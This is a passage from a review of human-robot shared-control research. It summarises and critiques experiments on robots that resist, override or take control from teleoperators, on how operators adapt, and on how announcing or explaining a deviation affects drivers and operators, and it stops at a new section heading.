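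The robot then weighs the better goal against disagreement with the operator. A person carrying a table with a robot can stop the table by holding on, so the robot has to give way to a stubborn partner to finish the job. An operator with a joystick cannot stop the arm this way, because only the robot's motors move it. A robot that counted only task success would ignore the joystick, so Nikolaidis and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement. The robot scores 11 for the better goal, 10 for the other and −0.32 for each step of disagreement. Leaving aside discounting and the operator's uncertainty, three steps of disagreement subtract 0.96, slightly less than the one point gained from the better goal, and four subtract 1.28. The robot therefore resists if the operator seems likely to switch soon and otherwise follows the operator.

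### The 2017 mutual-adaptation experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this robot with 51 people. Each person used a joystick to make the robot's arm clear two bottles off a table, and said beforehand which bottle they wanted to take first. The researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as the better goal. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots. The fixed robot always went to its own goal, the one-way robot followed the person's preference, and the mutual-adaptation robot used the model.

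| Robot | People | Told that it might not follow their inputs | People who steered to the bottle they had not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18 | No | Not reported, but the robot always went there |
| Mutual adaptation | 16 | Yes | 12 at least once, 9 in the final trial |
| One-way | 17 | Yes | 2 at least once |

Both of the last two groups had received notice, so notice can't explain the difference between them. Of the people who changed bottles with the mutual-adaptation robot, only one gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. The paper doesn't report whether the others changed because they thought the robot knew better or because they had given up. Three people switched in an earlier trial but went back to their own bottle in the last one, and the simplified calculation above doesn't allow for switching back.

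Performance here means only how often the arm reached the bottle that the person had not picked. The fixed robot got the maximum score by design. The mutual-adaptation robot came second and the one-way robot last, and the differences were statistically significant. The experiment shows that a persistent robot can change people's choices, at least when little is at stake, but it does not show that those choices improved.

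People with the mutual-adaptation robot gave it an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than the fixed robot's rating (p = 0.010), and also rated their collaboration with it more highly. However, people with the fixed robot had not been told that it might disregard them, so surprise may explain some of their distrust. The one-way robot had the highest trust ratings, though not significantly higher than the mutual-adaptation robot's. With 16 and 17 people in these two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of trust.

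Other tests gave similar results. In the 2016 study, participants trusted a robot that used the model more than one that pursued the best strategy regardless of the person, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that in shared manipulation, navigation around people and shared autonomy, teams performed better with a robot that used the model than with one that adapted to the person without trying to change their plan. Trust in the two robots was comparable. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) later added speech to the model.

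People can also learn from a deviation without adopting the robot's whole strategy. In a different table-clearing task, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot knock a bin off the table while reaching for a bottle. A person who sees this will probably move the bin next time, but still won't know that a second bottle is too heavy for the robot to lift. In this version of the model, α is the probability that the person learns the consequences of the action the robot has just taken, and the person then chooses the best response to it. The robot can therefore fail on purpose early, so that its partner learns its limits while there are still rounds left in which to use that knowledge. In an experiment with people, teams performed better when the robot used this model than when it assumed complete adaptation.

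Partial learning seems to better describe the operator at the pipe, who may start looking for low obstacles after the first halt but keep choosing the route.

### Steering the assistance

Aronson and Short doubt that designers can predict the operator's behaviour at all, because operators can respond to any assistance by changing their inputs, which undermines the prediction the assistance relied on. Aronson and Short therefore model the robot and leave the operator's behaviour unspecified. The operator provides inputs and sees the robot move, but can't see its internal estimates, and has to learn to steer the whole system.

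They apply this to a robot that uses the joystick only to guess the operator's goal. The robot keeps a score for each goal (the logarithm of its probability), and every joystick input adds to the scores. Engineers call a system that adds up its inputs an integrator. Suppose each push to the left raises the left bottle's lead over the right one by 1, and each push to the right lowers it by 1. An operator who pushes left 50 times and then changes their mind has to push right 51 times before the right bottle takes the lead.

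Aronson and Short suggest giving older inputs less weight. If the robot multiplies the lead by 0.8 before adding each new push, the lead can never exceed 5, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. Four pushes to the right are then enough to reverse it, however long the operator had been pushing left. This is a calculation about how the assistance behaves, and they leave evaluating the assistance to future user studies.

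The analysis also shows where the operator can take the robot. In open space, the robot heads for the average of the goals' positions, weighted by their probabilities. If two bottles are 1 metre apart and the robot gives the left one a probability of 70 per cent, it heads for a point 30 centimetres from the left bottle. By shifting the probabilities, the operator can stop the arm anywhere on the line between the bottles. But the arm always moves towards that line, so the operator can't back it away from both bottles. Aronson and Short think this indirect control may explain why people dislike such systems even when the assistance improves their results.

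The analysis assumes nothing about what operators want, so it can include people who exploit the assistance or whose goal isn't on the robot's list, but it can't predict how many such people there will be. Earlier user experiments by the same researchers support the general picture that people explore the assistance and adjust to it.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) try to predict the operator's behavior by assuming that people reason about the robot only to a limited depth. At the lowest level, the operator ignores the robot. The robot's first strategy is the best response to that operator, the operator's next strategy is the best response to that robot strategy, and so on.

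Suppose the operator and the robot should together push with 10 units of force, and each side's best push is half of the force still needed after the other's push. An operator who ignores the robot pushes with 5. A robot that predicts this pushes with 2.5, an operator who predicts 2.5 pushes with 3.75, and a robot that predicts 3.75 pushes with 3.125. As this reasoning continues, both pushes approach 3.33. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its push alone, and people who reason only one or two steps never reach it.

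The robot calculates five levels of operator behaviour in advance. During the task, it compares the actual movement with what each level would have produced, assigns a probability to each level, and chooses its best response to the mixture. In one simulated task, this reduced a combined measure of error and effort by 40.1 and 27.5 per cent compared with two simpler ways of using the same estimates. The robot's effort was 26, compared with 182 and 122 for the simpler methods. The simulated operator's effort was slightly higher, at 68 compared with 65 and 62, which is a drawback in a system meant to assist.

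Ascencio Trejo and colleagues drew their simulated operators from the same five levels that the robot was trying to identify, which made the test easier than one with people would be. Even so, in a second task with a simulated arm, the robot estimated the probability of level 3 at 36 per cent after a minute, when the true figure was 83 per cent.

The model also assumes that the robot knows the operator's goal and that the goal never changes, so it leaves out operators who change goals midway, whose difficulties Aronson and Short analyse. Its simulated operators also do not learn during the task. A real operator might notice that the robot does more when they do less, and reduce their effort to get more help.

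### Who adapts to whom

The models differ on whether the operator or the robot adapts, and therefore on what the robot should do when the operator repeats a command it has just resisted.

| Model | Who adapts | Effect of repeating the command | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect orders | The robot, to the operator's preferences | More evidence of what the operator wants, so the robot is more likely to obey | No |
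| Intelligent Disobedience Game | Neither learns, but the leader anticipates the follower's rule | None: the follower blocks a harmful action every time | No |
| Bounded memory | Both | The robot lowers its estimate of α and is more likely to give way | Yes |
| Control-theoretic view | The operator, to the assistance | Raises the score of the operator's goal until the robot changes course | Exploration and adjustment only |
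| Limited reasoning | The robot, to the operator's depth of reasoning | The robot revises its estimate of how the operator reasons and adjusts its force | No |

The experiments on the bounded-memory model support its main prediction, that some people will adopt a robot's plan if the robot persists. But the experiments compared robots with one another and did not test whether the chance of switching stays the same from one disagreement to the next. The 2017 experiment also did not include a hazard that only the robot could detect, so its results may not apply to intelligent disobedience.

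In three of the five models, an operator who keeps insisting is more likely to get their way. That is reasonable when the disagreement is about which bottle to pick up first, but in the pipe case it would make a collision more likely the more the operator insisted. The Intelligent Disobedience Game avoids this problem because its follower never gives in, which is safe only when the follower is right.

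## Experiments in which the robot overrides motion commands

When a robot changes its operators' movements, some operators follow it, some fight it, and others use it to save effort or test its limits. Fighting is the hardest response to interpret, because operators may dislike losing control or may be correcting a robot that has misjudged what they want. Most of the experiments below did not separate these explanations, and none varied what operators knew about the deviations in advance.

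### A robot that avoids the user's target

To build a robot that deliberately goes against its user, researchers must first predict what the user wants. In *Rebellion and Obedience*, Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas (2019) made these predictions for people using a handheld robot, a tool with a trigger and a tip that can move by itself. People used it to copy a pattern of blocks on a television screen. They pointed the tip at a block to pick it up, then at a matching place in the pattern to put it down. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and a program used the last four seconds of gaze to estimate their next target.

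In tests with the tip held still, the program correctly predicted which block people would pick up 88 per cent of the time just before they did so, but only 58 per cent of the time one second earlier. It was better at predicting where they would put the block, and was right 93 per cent of the time just beforehand and 80 per cent of the time a second and a half earlier.

Twenty new people then used the robot with its tip moving, and the researchers analysed data from 18 of them. Each person did the task once in each of three modes, in random order. In one mode the tip moved towards the target that the program calculated to be most likely, in the "rebel" mode it moved towards the least likely one, and in the third it moved towards a random target. The researchers told people only that the robot would move and try to help.

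People reported significantly more frustration in rebel mode than when the robot followed their predicted intention. (The paper gives the p-value as 0.19 in the text and .019 in the table, and only .019 is consistent with the claim of significance.) Frustration with random movement fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The robot's mode had no detectable effect on the combined NASA-TLX score or on the number of blocks completed per minute.

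Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas also noticed more corrective moves in rebel mode. People rushed towards the block they wanted, then had to correct course because the tip was aiming at another. This observation comes from a qualitative review of the trials, and the paper gives no count. Other people began to follow the robot's lead, and one found this easier "because I did not have to think much".

People could place the blocks in any order, so following the robot put them at little disadvantage, which may explain why performance didn't drop. With only 18 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate drop.

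The frustration result is weaker evidence about overriding than it seems. Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas assumed that a robot that went against people's plans would frustrate them, and used the frustration ratings to check whether the program had predicted those plans correctly. Anyone who uses the same ratings to show that being overridden is frustrating has to assume that the predictions were right. They probably were most of the time, given the earlier accuracy figures, but those figures came from a robot that did not move. Wrong predictions would have made the modes more alike, since they may lead a rebel robot to go where the user wants by accident.

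The rebel robot also had no good reason to deviate, such as protecting someone or correcting a mistake, and people had heard that it would try to help. Their frustration may therefore be weak evidence of how people would react to intelligent disobedience.

### Learning to steer the assistance

Corrective moves are responses to single movements of the robot. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) examines whether people also work out how the assistance behaves and change their whole way of steering. Many assistance programs are designed on the assumption that they don't, and infer the user's goal from the joystick as if the user would give the same input without any assistance.

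In the first of two experiments, 24 people, most of them students, used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into drifting bubbles. The ball was hard to aim because it could cross the window in under two-thirds of a second. Everyone played three 60-second games in counterbalanced order, with the weight of the program's command set to 0, 0.5 or 1. At a weight of 1, the keys affected the ball only by changing the program's estimate of which bubble the player wanted to hit.

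People popped significantly more bubbles each time the program's weight went up. They pressed keys for less of the time at a weight of 1 than at the other two settings. After each game, they described their strategy in their own words. One researcher sorted the answers under seven headings, and a second checked the sorting. The table shows how many of the 24 people gave an answer under each heading. One person's answers could fall under several headings.

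| What people described | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific strategy, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Active control | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Aiming at clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Random control | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimal input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

At equal weights, many people steered towards a group of bubbles and left the fine aiming to the program. At a weight of 1, several thought they had no control, so some pressed keys at random and others did almost nothing. This was a reasonable way to adapt, but it rested on a partly mistaken idea of the system, since their input still influenced where the ball went.

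The recorded key presses matched these descriptions. People changed direction less at a weight of 0.5 than at 0, and least at 1. Aronson and Short take this as evidence that people had changed their strategies, rather than describing the same behaviour differently.

But the same strategy can produce different key presses with and without assistance. For example, a player who always presses towards the nearest bubble will reverse less often with assistance, because the ball overshoots less. The players' own descriptions are therefore needed to show that they adapted deliberately. These descriptions are fairly convincing at a weight of 1, where players said they had given up their old strategy, although one question asked whether they had changed strategy and may have encouraged that answer.

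### Reaching the cup anyway

In Aronson and Short's second experiment, the assistance worked against the user. They set up a robot arm beside a public walkway and invited passers-by to use it to pick up one of two cups filled with sweets. People steered the arm horizontally with a small joystick and pressed a button to lower it. They could keep steering as it descended, and the gripper closed at a fixed height.

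The program assisted people as if they wanted to reach one of three points arranged in a triangle around the cups. The cups were not among these goals, so the assistance drew the arm away from them. Each person made four attempts with equal weights and then four more at a difficulty that depended on how well they had done. The analysis included data from thirty people.

| Second set | People | Robot's weight | Arm speed | Successes in first set | Successes in second set |
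|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 16 | 0.2 | Half | 9 of 64 | 61 of 64 |
| Unchanged | 9 | 0.5 | Normal | 18 of 36 | 16 of 36 |
| Harder | 5 | 0.8 | One and a half times normal | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

People succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts in the first set. Aronson and Short report only this total, but the split between groups follows from the rule they used to assign people. Seven people failed all four of their first attempts, but everyone picked up a cup at least once by the end. The near-perfect results at the easier level can't be attributed to the lower weight alone, because the arm also moved at half speed.

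Several people described holding the arm steady above a cup before starting the descent. One reported positioning it so well that it needed no further steering on the way down, although it shifted a little. They were in effect holding the arm between the program's goals, a use the researchers had not planned. Another person first moved the arm around to see how it responded. A program that treats every movement as a step towards a goal will misinterpret this kind of probing.

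Aronson and Short argue that someone who steered as if there were no assistance would have failed, so people who succeeded must have adapted. Success alone doesn't establish this, because a person could compensate for the assistance by pushing back whenever the arm drifts, without realising that a program was causing the drift. No one attempted the task without assistance, so the experiment can't show how much harder the assistance made it.

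The five people at the harder level provide better evidence. With the robot's weight at 0.8, they couldn't hold the arm in place by force and had to steer in a way that also changed the program's estimate of their goal. They still succeeded half the time, but they were the five best performers out of 30, so most people might not manage this.

Participants also showed some sign of learning. Aronson and Short compared each person's first two attempts in each set with their last two. Thirteen people had one more success in the later attempts, four had one fewer and 13 had the same number, an average gain of 0.3 successes out of four (p < 0.03). The nine people who stayed at the same difficulty did no better in the second set than in the first, but this is weak evidence against learning. The researchers had rotated the triangle between the sets, and people chosen for an above-average first score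 would tend to do slightly worse the next time.

The two experiments, together with users' own accounts, make it likely that some users adapt deliberately. The experiments don't show that people dislike being overridden, because in the cup experiment the robot was wrong every time and users had to work against it to succeed.

### Exploiting and opposing the same help

People can also disagree with a robot that is trying to reach the same object. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, compared two kinds of help for picking up objects with a robot arm. The simpler method picks the most likely object and helps only when the hand is close to it. The newer method helps towards all the objects at once, according to how likely each is to be the user's goal:

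expected cost of a movement = sum over objects of (probability of the object × cost of reaching it after that movement)

The robot chooses movements that lower this cost, with a penalty for departing from the user's command. If all three objects are ahead of the hand, moving forward helps it reach any of them, so the arm moves forward before the program has identified which one the user wants. "Hindsight optimization" is a shortcut in the calculation that treats the goal as if it will become known at the next step.

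Ten people with robotics experience, but none with this system, picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. Half used the simpler method first. The researchers did not explain how either method worked.

People were significantly faster with the newer method (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021). Yet they may have preferred the simpler, slower method. On a scale from 1 (prefer the simpler method) to 7 (prefer the newer one), the average was 2.9, though this was not significantly different from the neutral score of 4. One person who had become faster with the newer method still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

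Some people who preferred the newer method changed how they steered to take advantage of it. They let the arm move mostly on its own and gave only enough input to guide it to the right object. One person gave no input along one axis in any of the three trials, because the arm always moved towards all the objects along that axis anyway. This is a mild form of exploiting, since the program's model assumed users would steer as if they had no help.

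People who preferred the simpler method often opposed the newer one. To see why, Javdani and colleagues calculated what the assistance would have done in each trial if the program had known the user's goal from the start. They plotted a trial from one of these people, in which the joystick input sometimes opposed even this ideal assistance, so a wrong guess about the object can't fully explain the opposition. They suggest the robot wasn't doing the task the way the user wanted. The program's cost function depended on distance, so the arm might have headed for the right object along a path the user wouldn't have chosen.

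A robot can therefore predict the goal correctly and still mispredict the movement. For example, an operator who wants to approach a cup from the left will push against an arm that takes the direct route. This mismatch is another possible explanation for the opposition, though operators may also dislike losing control. The plotted trial is a single example, and Javdani and colleagues don't report how often the same thing happened with other users.

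Opposition may also fade with practice. One person disliked the newer method at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Each person made only three recorded grasps per method, so the experiment couldn't show how many others would have changed their minds.

### Testing the limits of a safety controller

A robot that intervenes only when it predicts danger doesn't need to guess the user's goal. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) describes a controller of this kind for two simulated vehicles, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance and a race car. At each moment, the controller predicts the results of about 10,000 possible commands, rejects any that would make the robot fall or take the car off the road, and carries out the remaining command closest to the user's, so a safe command is almost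 unchanged.

Twenty people drove each vehicle ten times with the controller and ten times without it. They could drive however they liked as long as they tried to stay safe. They knew that a computer would help in some trials, but not how. The controller significantly increased the proportion of safe trials and the time before a failure (p < 0.005 for both vehicles).

Broad and colleagues noticed that people tested the controller by driving at the edge of safety and sometimes trying to make the vehicle fail. Without the controller, people were much more cautious. Broad and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not explained how the controller would help, though they also think people naturally explore while learning.

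The paper mentions this behavior in its discussion but gives no count of how many people did it or how often. Someone driving at the edge may have been testing the controller, or may have been relying on it to prevent a crash. Testing also carried little risk, because a simulated crash only ended the trial. People in a real vehicle might be more careful.

The recorded inputs are inconclusive. In the race car, the average gap between the user's command and the nearest safe one was 0.07 with the controller and 0.05 without it, which is consistent with riskier driving. But the gap varied widely, and Broad and colleagues report no test of the difference. For the balancing robot, the gap was 0.46 without the controller and 0.21 with it. They attribute this to users controlling the robot better, but the controller may simply have kept the robot upright, where more commands are safe.

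On average, people said they preferred having the assistance and were not frustrated by it. Five of the six survey statements were worded favourably to the controller, which may have raised the ratings somewhat. Still, the ratings suggest that people don't necessarily resent a robot for overriding their commands, at least if it steps in only to prevent failure.

Even this controller sometimes rejects a command that would have been safe because the user was about to correct it. The controller predicts danger by assuming that the user will keep giving nearly the same command. A skilled driver who approaches a bend quickly and intends to brake late may therefore have good reason to object to being overridden.

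### Robots that take control

Some robots take over the driving completely, and the operator then has to take control back. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested a program that can switch a robot between manual and autonomous driving when progress is poor. It compares the robot's speed towards its destination with the speed that an ideal planner would expect, and averages the shortfall over time:

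new average = 0.06 × current shortfall + 0.94 × previous average

The program treats an average of about 0.07 metres per second as large. A stationary robot has a shortfall of 0.1, so if the average starts at zero, it passes that level after 20 updates. The researchers chose these values to best match when operators in an earlier experiment had switched modes themselves. The program doesn't switch while the robot is reversing, because the driver is probably trying to get out of a tight spot. Each time it switches, an alarm sounds, a voice announces the new mode and a message appears on the screen.

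In a simulation, 16 people drove a robot through an arena and back while coping with sensor noise and a distracting mental-rotation task. In a second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot through part of a university building to find stuffed animals that represented disaster victims.

| Experiment | Who could switch modes | Average time | Workload | Switches per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator | 419 seconds | 43.6 | 10.4 |
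| Simulation | Operator and robot | 374 seconds | 33.2 | 13.6, including 1.3 by the robot |
| Simulation | Robot | 392 seconds | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Real robot | Nobody (manual driving only) | 366 seconds | 38.9 | None |
| Real robot | Operator | 328 seconds | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Operator and robot | 350 seconds | 29.9 | 15.1, including 3.4 by the robot |

In the simulation, people seemed to do better when the robot could take control, but the operator-only results came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The two arrangements in which the robot could take control are easier to compare, because people tried both in the same experiment in counterbalanced order. They were faster when both they and the robot could switch control, but reported slightly less workload when only the robot could (p = 0.05).

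Letting the robot take over did not change people's habits much. Those who had switched often in the earlier experiment also switched often in this one (a correlation of 0.85). Most said they trusted the robot to take control if needed, and one expected it to "do something meaningful" even if completely neglected. This trust may have let people concentrate on the mental-rotation task, but it is also a form of reliance.

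With the real robot, sharing the right to switch was not significantly faster than either alternative. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to conflicts over control. When some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or manoeuvred slowly through a narrow gap, the program detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving. The operators then switched back to finish what they were doing. The program waited a couple of seconds after each switch before it could switch again, but this did not prevent the conflicts. Many operators said they generally trusted the robot, but felt restricted and found it intrusive at times.

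Here the operators opposed the robot because it had misinterpreted what they were doing. The program had the destination but could not detect that the operator had stopped to read a sign. Chiou and colleagues propose giving such programs more contextual information, so that they can distinguish a neglected robot from one that an operator is carefully manoeuvring.

The number of switches fits this account. Operators made about 11.7 switches per trial when the robot could also switch, compared with 9.1 when it could not. If all of the extra 2.6 were reversals, operators reversed about three-quarters of the robot's 3.4 switches, but Chiou and colleagues don't report how many were. The robot also switched more often in slower trials (a correlation of 0.68). Conflicts may have slowed people down, or the robot may have intervened more often with people who were already struggling.

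*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared letting the operator decide when to switch control with letting the robot decide, in a simulated office. When the robot decided, operators worked more efficiently and had a lower workload, but they felt less aware of what was going on around the robot. An operator who has lost track of the surroundings will find it harder to judge whether the robot was right to take over.

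### Sense of agency when the robot knows the goal

Collier and colleagues found that people lost agency when the robot's input had more weight. Wrong goals can't explain this loss, because the program's goal was the object they wanted. The weights were preset, and participants did not know them.

Most of the loss occurred in the middle of the range. Answers to all four agency questions were not significantly different between weights of 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1, but every other pair of weights differed. A small amount of assistance may therefore reduce people's sense of control only slightly, though a study with 24 people could have missed a small loss.

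People could also often detect the change in assistance. They made five pairs of grasps and said after each pair which grasp had more help. When the assistance weights differed by 0.1, most people thought the help was equal, but when the difference was at least 0.2, more people answered correctly than incorrectly.

The trade-off between agency and a short path is less certain, because Collier and colleagues calculated the correlation across all five weights together. A higher weight straightens the path and lowers the sense of agency, so path length and agency could be correlated even if they were unrelated at any given weight. Some grasps at high weights had nearly ideal paths and still received agency ratings above neutral.

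The link they found between agency and the disagreement angle is also partly automatic, because that angle tends to grow with the weight even if the user's steering stays the same.

In a separate part of the study, people could set the weight themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. Each made eight attempts to grasp a thin bottle or a golf ball on a tee, for a total of 192. The researchers said that speed did not matter.

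In 54 per cent of attempts, the average weight was at or near 0.5. In 20 per cent it was around 1, and in only 5 per cent it was around 0. People left the dial alone during two-thirds of the attempts, and made a change large enough to notice in only 16 per cent. Collier and colleagues think the starting value may have influenced people, and that using the dial while steering may have taken too much effort.

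Even so, people who strongly disliked being overridden could have turned the assistance off before they started, and few did. About four times as many attempts had nearly full assistance as had none. This suggests that a weaker sense of agency doesn't always make people reject a robot's help, at least when the robot knows the goal and people can choose how much help to accept. But Collier and colleagues measured agency only when the weights were preset, so their results don't show whether choosing the weight protects people's sense of agency.

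The study also doesn't report whether people pushed against the arm. The joystick records could better test whether people oppose correct assistance. If the angle between the user's command and the robot's command grew as the weight given to the robot's command increased, people would be resisting more even though the robot was heading for the right object. Researchers would still need to ask whether users wanted a different path to it.

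## Experiments on announcing and explaining a deviation

Operators sometimes behave differently when a robot tells them what it is about to do or why. But no published experiment appears to have compared operators who were warned of a deviation with operators who experienced the same deviation without warning. The evidence comes from experiments that varied the wording of a message, removed an alert, or changed what operators knew and something else at the same time.

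### Intelligent disobedience in teleoperation

Somasundaram, Kiselev and Loutfi, at Örebro University in Sweden, proposed intelligent disobedience as a way to keep a remote operator's errors from causing failures. Wallbridge, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) describe these errors in *Errors, Mistakes, and Failures in Humans and Robots*. Operators give wrong, ambiguous or incomplete commands, misjudge what the robot can do, or use it in conditions it was not built for. Often this is because they misunderstand the robot, lack training or have too much to attend to. Telling operators about a deviation might help those who misunderstand the robot or lack training, but it gives an overloaded operator one more thing to read.

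Örebro University's publication list for Kavyaa Somasundaram contains three papers on intelligent disobedience, all from 2023. The only available account of a user experiment on the same idea is *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting. It gives no authors or date, so it is unclear whether the Örebro group ran the experiment. The summary's figures need checking against the original paper.

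Forty people steered a simulated underwater robot in a game where they collected rings. The experiment used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person produces some or all of the behaviour that participants attribute to the robot. In the control condition, people steered manually. In the automatic condition, the robot intervened when the operator made an error and corrected it for them. In the choice condition, the robot intervened but let the operator choose what happened next.

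| Average | Manual control | Automatic correction | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings collected | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| Completion time | 7.0 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Collisions | 15.1 | 11.7 | 13.6 |

There were 23 per cent fewer collisions than under manual control when the robot corrected errors automatically, and 10 per cent fewer when operators had a choice. Runs with a choice took 48 seconds longer on average than automatic ones, perhaps because choosing took time. But OwnYourAI gives no standard deviations or significance tests, so these differences could be due to chance.

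The experiment detected no loss of performance from disobedience, but this does not show that there was none. If the 40 people were divided evenly among the three conditions, each group had about 13, and a difference between two groups would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

The results also depended on the kind of error. Psychologists distinguish slips, in which someone means to do the right thing but does something else, from lapses, in which they forget a step, and mistakes, in which the plan is wrong. Offering a choice worked best for mistakes, succeeding 73 per cent of the time, while automatic correction worked best for lapses. Neither worked well for slips, and operators often interrupted the robot's attempts to correct them.

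One possible reason is that people who make a slip already know what they meant to do. Someone who pushes the stick left instead of right will probably notice and reverse it, just as the robot starts its own correction. But a person with a mistaken plan has no reason to change it until the robot tells them about the problem.

Operators accepted the robot's help slightly more often when it was automatic, but generally preferred having a choice. The two acceptance rates may not be comparable, because an operator can accept an automatic correction by doing nothing but has to decide to accept one the robot offers. In interviews, operators disliked abrupt, unexplained takeovers and wanted to be able to overrule the robot, especially after minor errors.

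These interviews suggest that operators want notice, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of notice. The control condition had no disobedience, and the other two conditions differed in who decided on the correction. Offering a choice also tells the operator that something is wrong, so operators who were given a choice were also given notice.

Researchers could separate the effects of notice and choice with three versions of the same robot. The first would correct errors silently, the second would announce the same corrections, and the third would announce them and let the operator refuse. The difference between the first two would be the effect of notice, and the difference between the last two would be the effect of choice. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) draws a similar distinction for robots that come too close to people, treating a reduced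 sense of control and a reduced understanding as two ways automatic decisions can undermine trust. A veto would restore some control even if the operator still didn't know why the robot had intervened, while an explanation would restore some understanding even if the operator couldn't refuse the correction.

### What notice may change

Announcing a deviation could help operators predict the robot, make them more cautious, or make them more willing to let it take over. Each of these effects could reduce the time operators spend opposing the robot. But the three effects should lead operators to behave differently when there is no hazard, and when the robot is wrong.

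| Effect of notice | On a clear stretch | Near a hazard | If the robot halts by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prediction | Drives as before | Avoids commands that the robot will block | Checks, then insists |
| Greater caution | Slows down | Slows down early | Checks for longer before insisting |
| Greater willingness to hand over control | Gives less input | Leaves the robot to stop or steer | Accepts the halt |

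Suppose an instructor tells operators that the inspection robot halts for pipes below the camera's view. An operator who can now predict the halts might tilt the camera down before entering a room with pipes. A more cautious operator might drive slowly everywhere, which would prevent some collisions but lengthen the inspection. An operator who relies on the robot to halt might stop looking for pipes, and would hit the first one the sensor missed.

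The content of the message probably affects which of these happens. *CoRI* (2025), a paper on robots that move close to people's bodies, identifies three things worth communicating: the robot's overall intention, the details of its movement, and what it needs the person to do. At the pipe, such a message might be "Avoiding a pipe. Stopping now. Check the lower camera." The first sentence helps the operator predict the next halt, and the last prompts a check that the operator might otherwise leave to the robot.

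In the *CoRI* experiment, 16 people experienced three tasks with two movements each, and each movement came with a detailed description, a scripted sentence or no message. The scripted sentence only named the part of the body the robot was moving towards. Participants rated statements such as "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action", which measures their confidence but not whether their predictions were correct. They also didn't steer the robot, so the ratings can't show whether a better description would change an operator's commands.

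### Telling people what to do, or giving a reason

A robot can try to change its operator's plan by asking for a particular action, or by providing information and leaving the decision to the operator. Nikolaidis and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, which extends their bounded-memory model to speech. At each step, the robot could either move or speak. When it spoke, it either told its partner what to do or described its internal state, the information behind its decisions.

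Commands from the robot were the most effective way to get people to adopt its strategy, and people continued to trust the robot. Statements about the robot's state were less reliable. Many participants doubted these statements when the robot did not explain its actions sufficiently.

This does not show that reasons work worse than commands in general. "I know a better way" and "there is a pipe 20 centimetres high in front of the wheels" both state what the robot believes, but the operator can check only the second. Slavkovik and colleagues retell a story by Cohen and Levesque in which a household robot agrees to fetch a beer and never brings it. When its owner asks why, the robot answers that it decided to do something else, which is accurate but gives no reason for the decision, and the owner sends it back to the manufacturer.

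The success of commands is also ambiguous. An operator who obeys "turn left" changes strategy but may not learn why left is better, and would then need another command if the pipe were on the right next time. The experiment is therefore evidence that speech can make people more willing to follow a robot, but much weaker evidence that it helps them understand one. Another experiment could test understanding by silencing the robot after several rounds and moving the pipe.

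If a robot's commands are effective because people follow them without checking the reasons, people will probably also follow some that are based on a faulty sensor reading. Stating the reason gives the operator a chance to catch the error, provided there is time to check.

### A car that explained its braking

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, tested explanations on drivers who had little time to check anything. Sixty-four people drove a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Just before it braked, some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard nothing. Varying the action and the reason separately also let the researchers test whether the two worked differently together.

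Drivers who heard a message stating only the action drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. A manufacturer that chose the message drivers preferred would therefore have picked a less safe one.

Hearing the action helped only when drivers also heard the reason. Drivers who hear "The car is braking" learn something they are about to feel anyway, and still have to work out whether there is a hazard or a fault. They may also infer that the car has the situation under control and that they can leave it to the car. "Obstacle ahead" directs their attention to the road, which could help them predict what the car will do or make them drive more carefully.

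The combined message could have made drivers more cautious than the reason alone did, which would fit both the safer driving and the negative feelings. It also gave drivers more to listen to, which some may have disliked. The overall results can't distinguish between these explanations. Having the car sometimes brake for no good reason would help to separate caution from reliance, as with the halt at an empty floor.

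The reason in this experiment was two words long and referred to something drivers could look for immediately. Drivers might not cope as well with a reason that took several seconds to hear or that concerned something out of sight, as the pipe would be for a remote operator. The messages came before every intervention, so the experiment doesn't show whether drivers who had learned how the car behaved would still need them.

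### Alerts and unnecessary interventions

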